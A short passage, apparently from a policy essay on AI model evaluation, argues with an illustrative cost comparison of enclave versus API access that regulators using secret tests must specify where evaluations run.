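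The evidence suggests that law can get reluctant providers to take part, and that technology can help make the terms acceptable. In the illustrative calculation, the provider that feared a bad result would lose $7 million by accepting the enclave, so it would agree if refusing cost more than that. But if the law let the provider choose the arrangement, it would offer the API, which would cost it only $2.5 million, and an evaluator with a secret test would still refuse that offer. A regulator that wanted to use secret tests would therefore have to specify where the evaluation runs as well as what access the provider must give.
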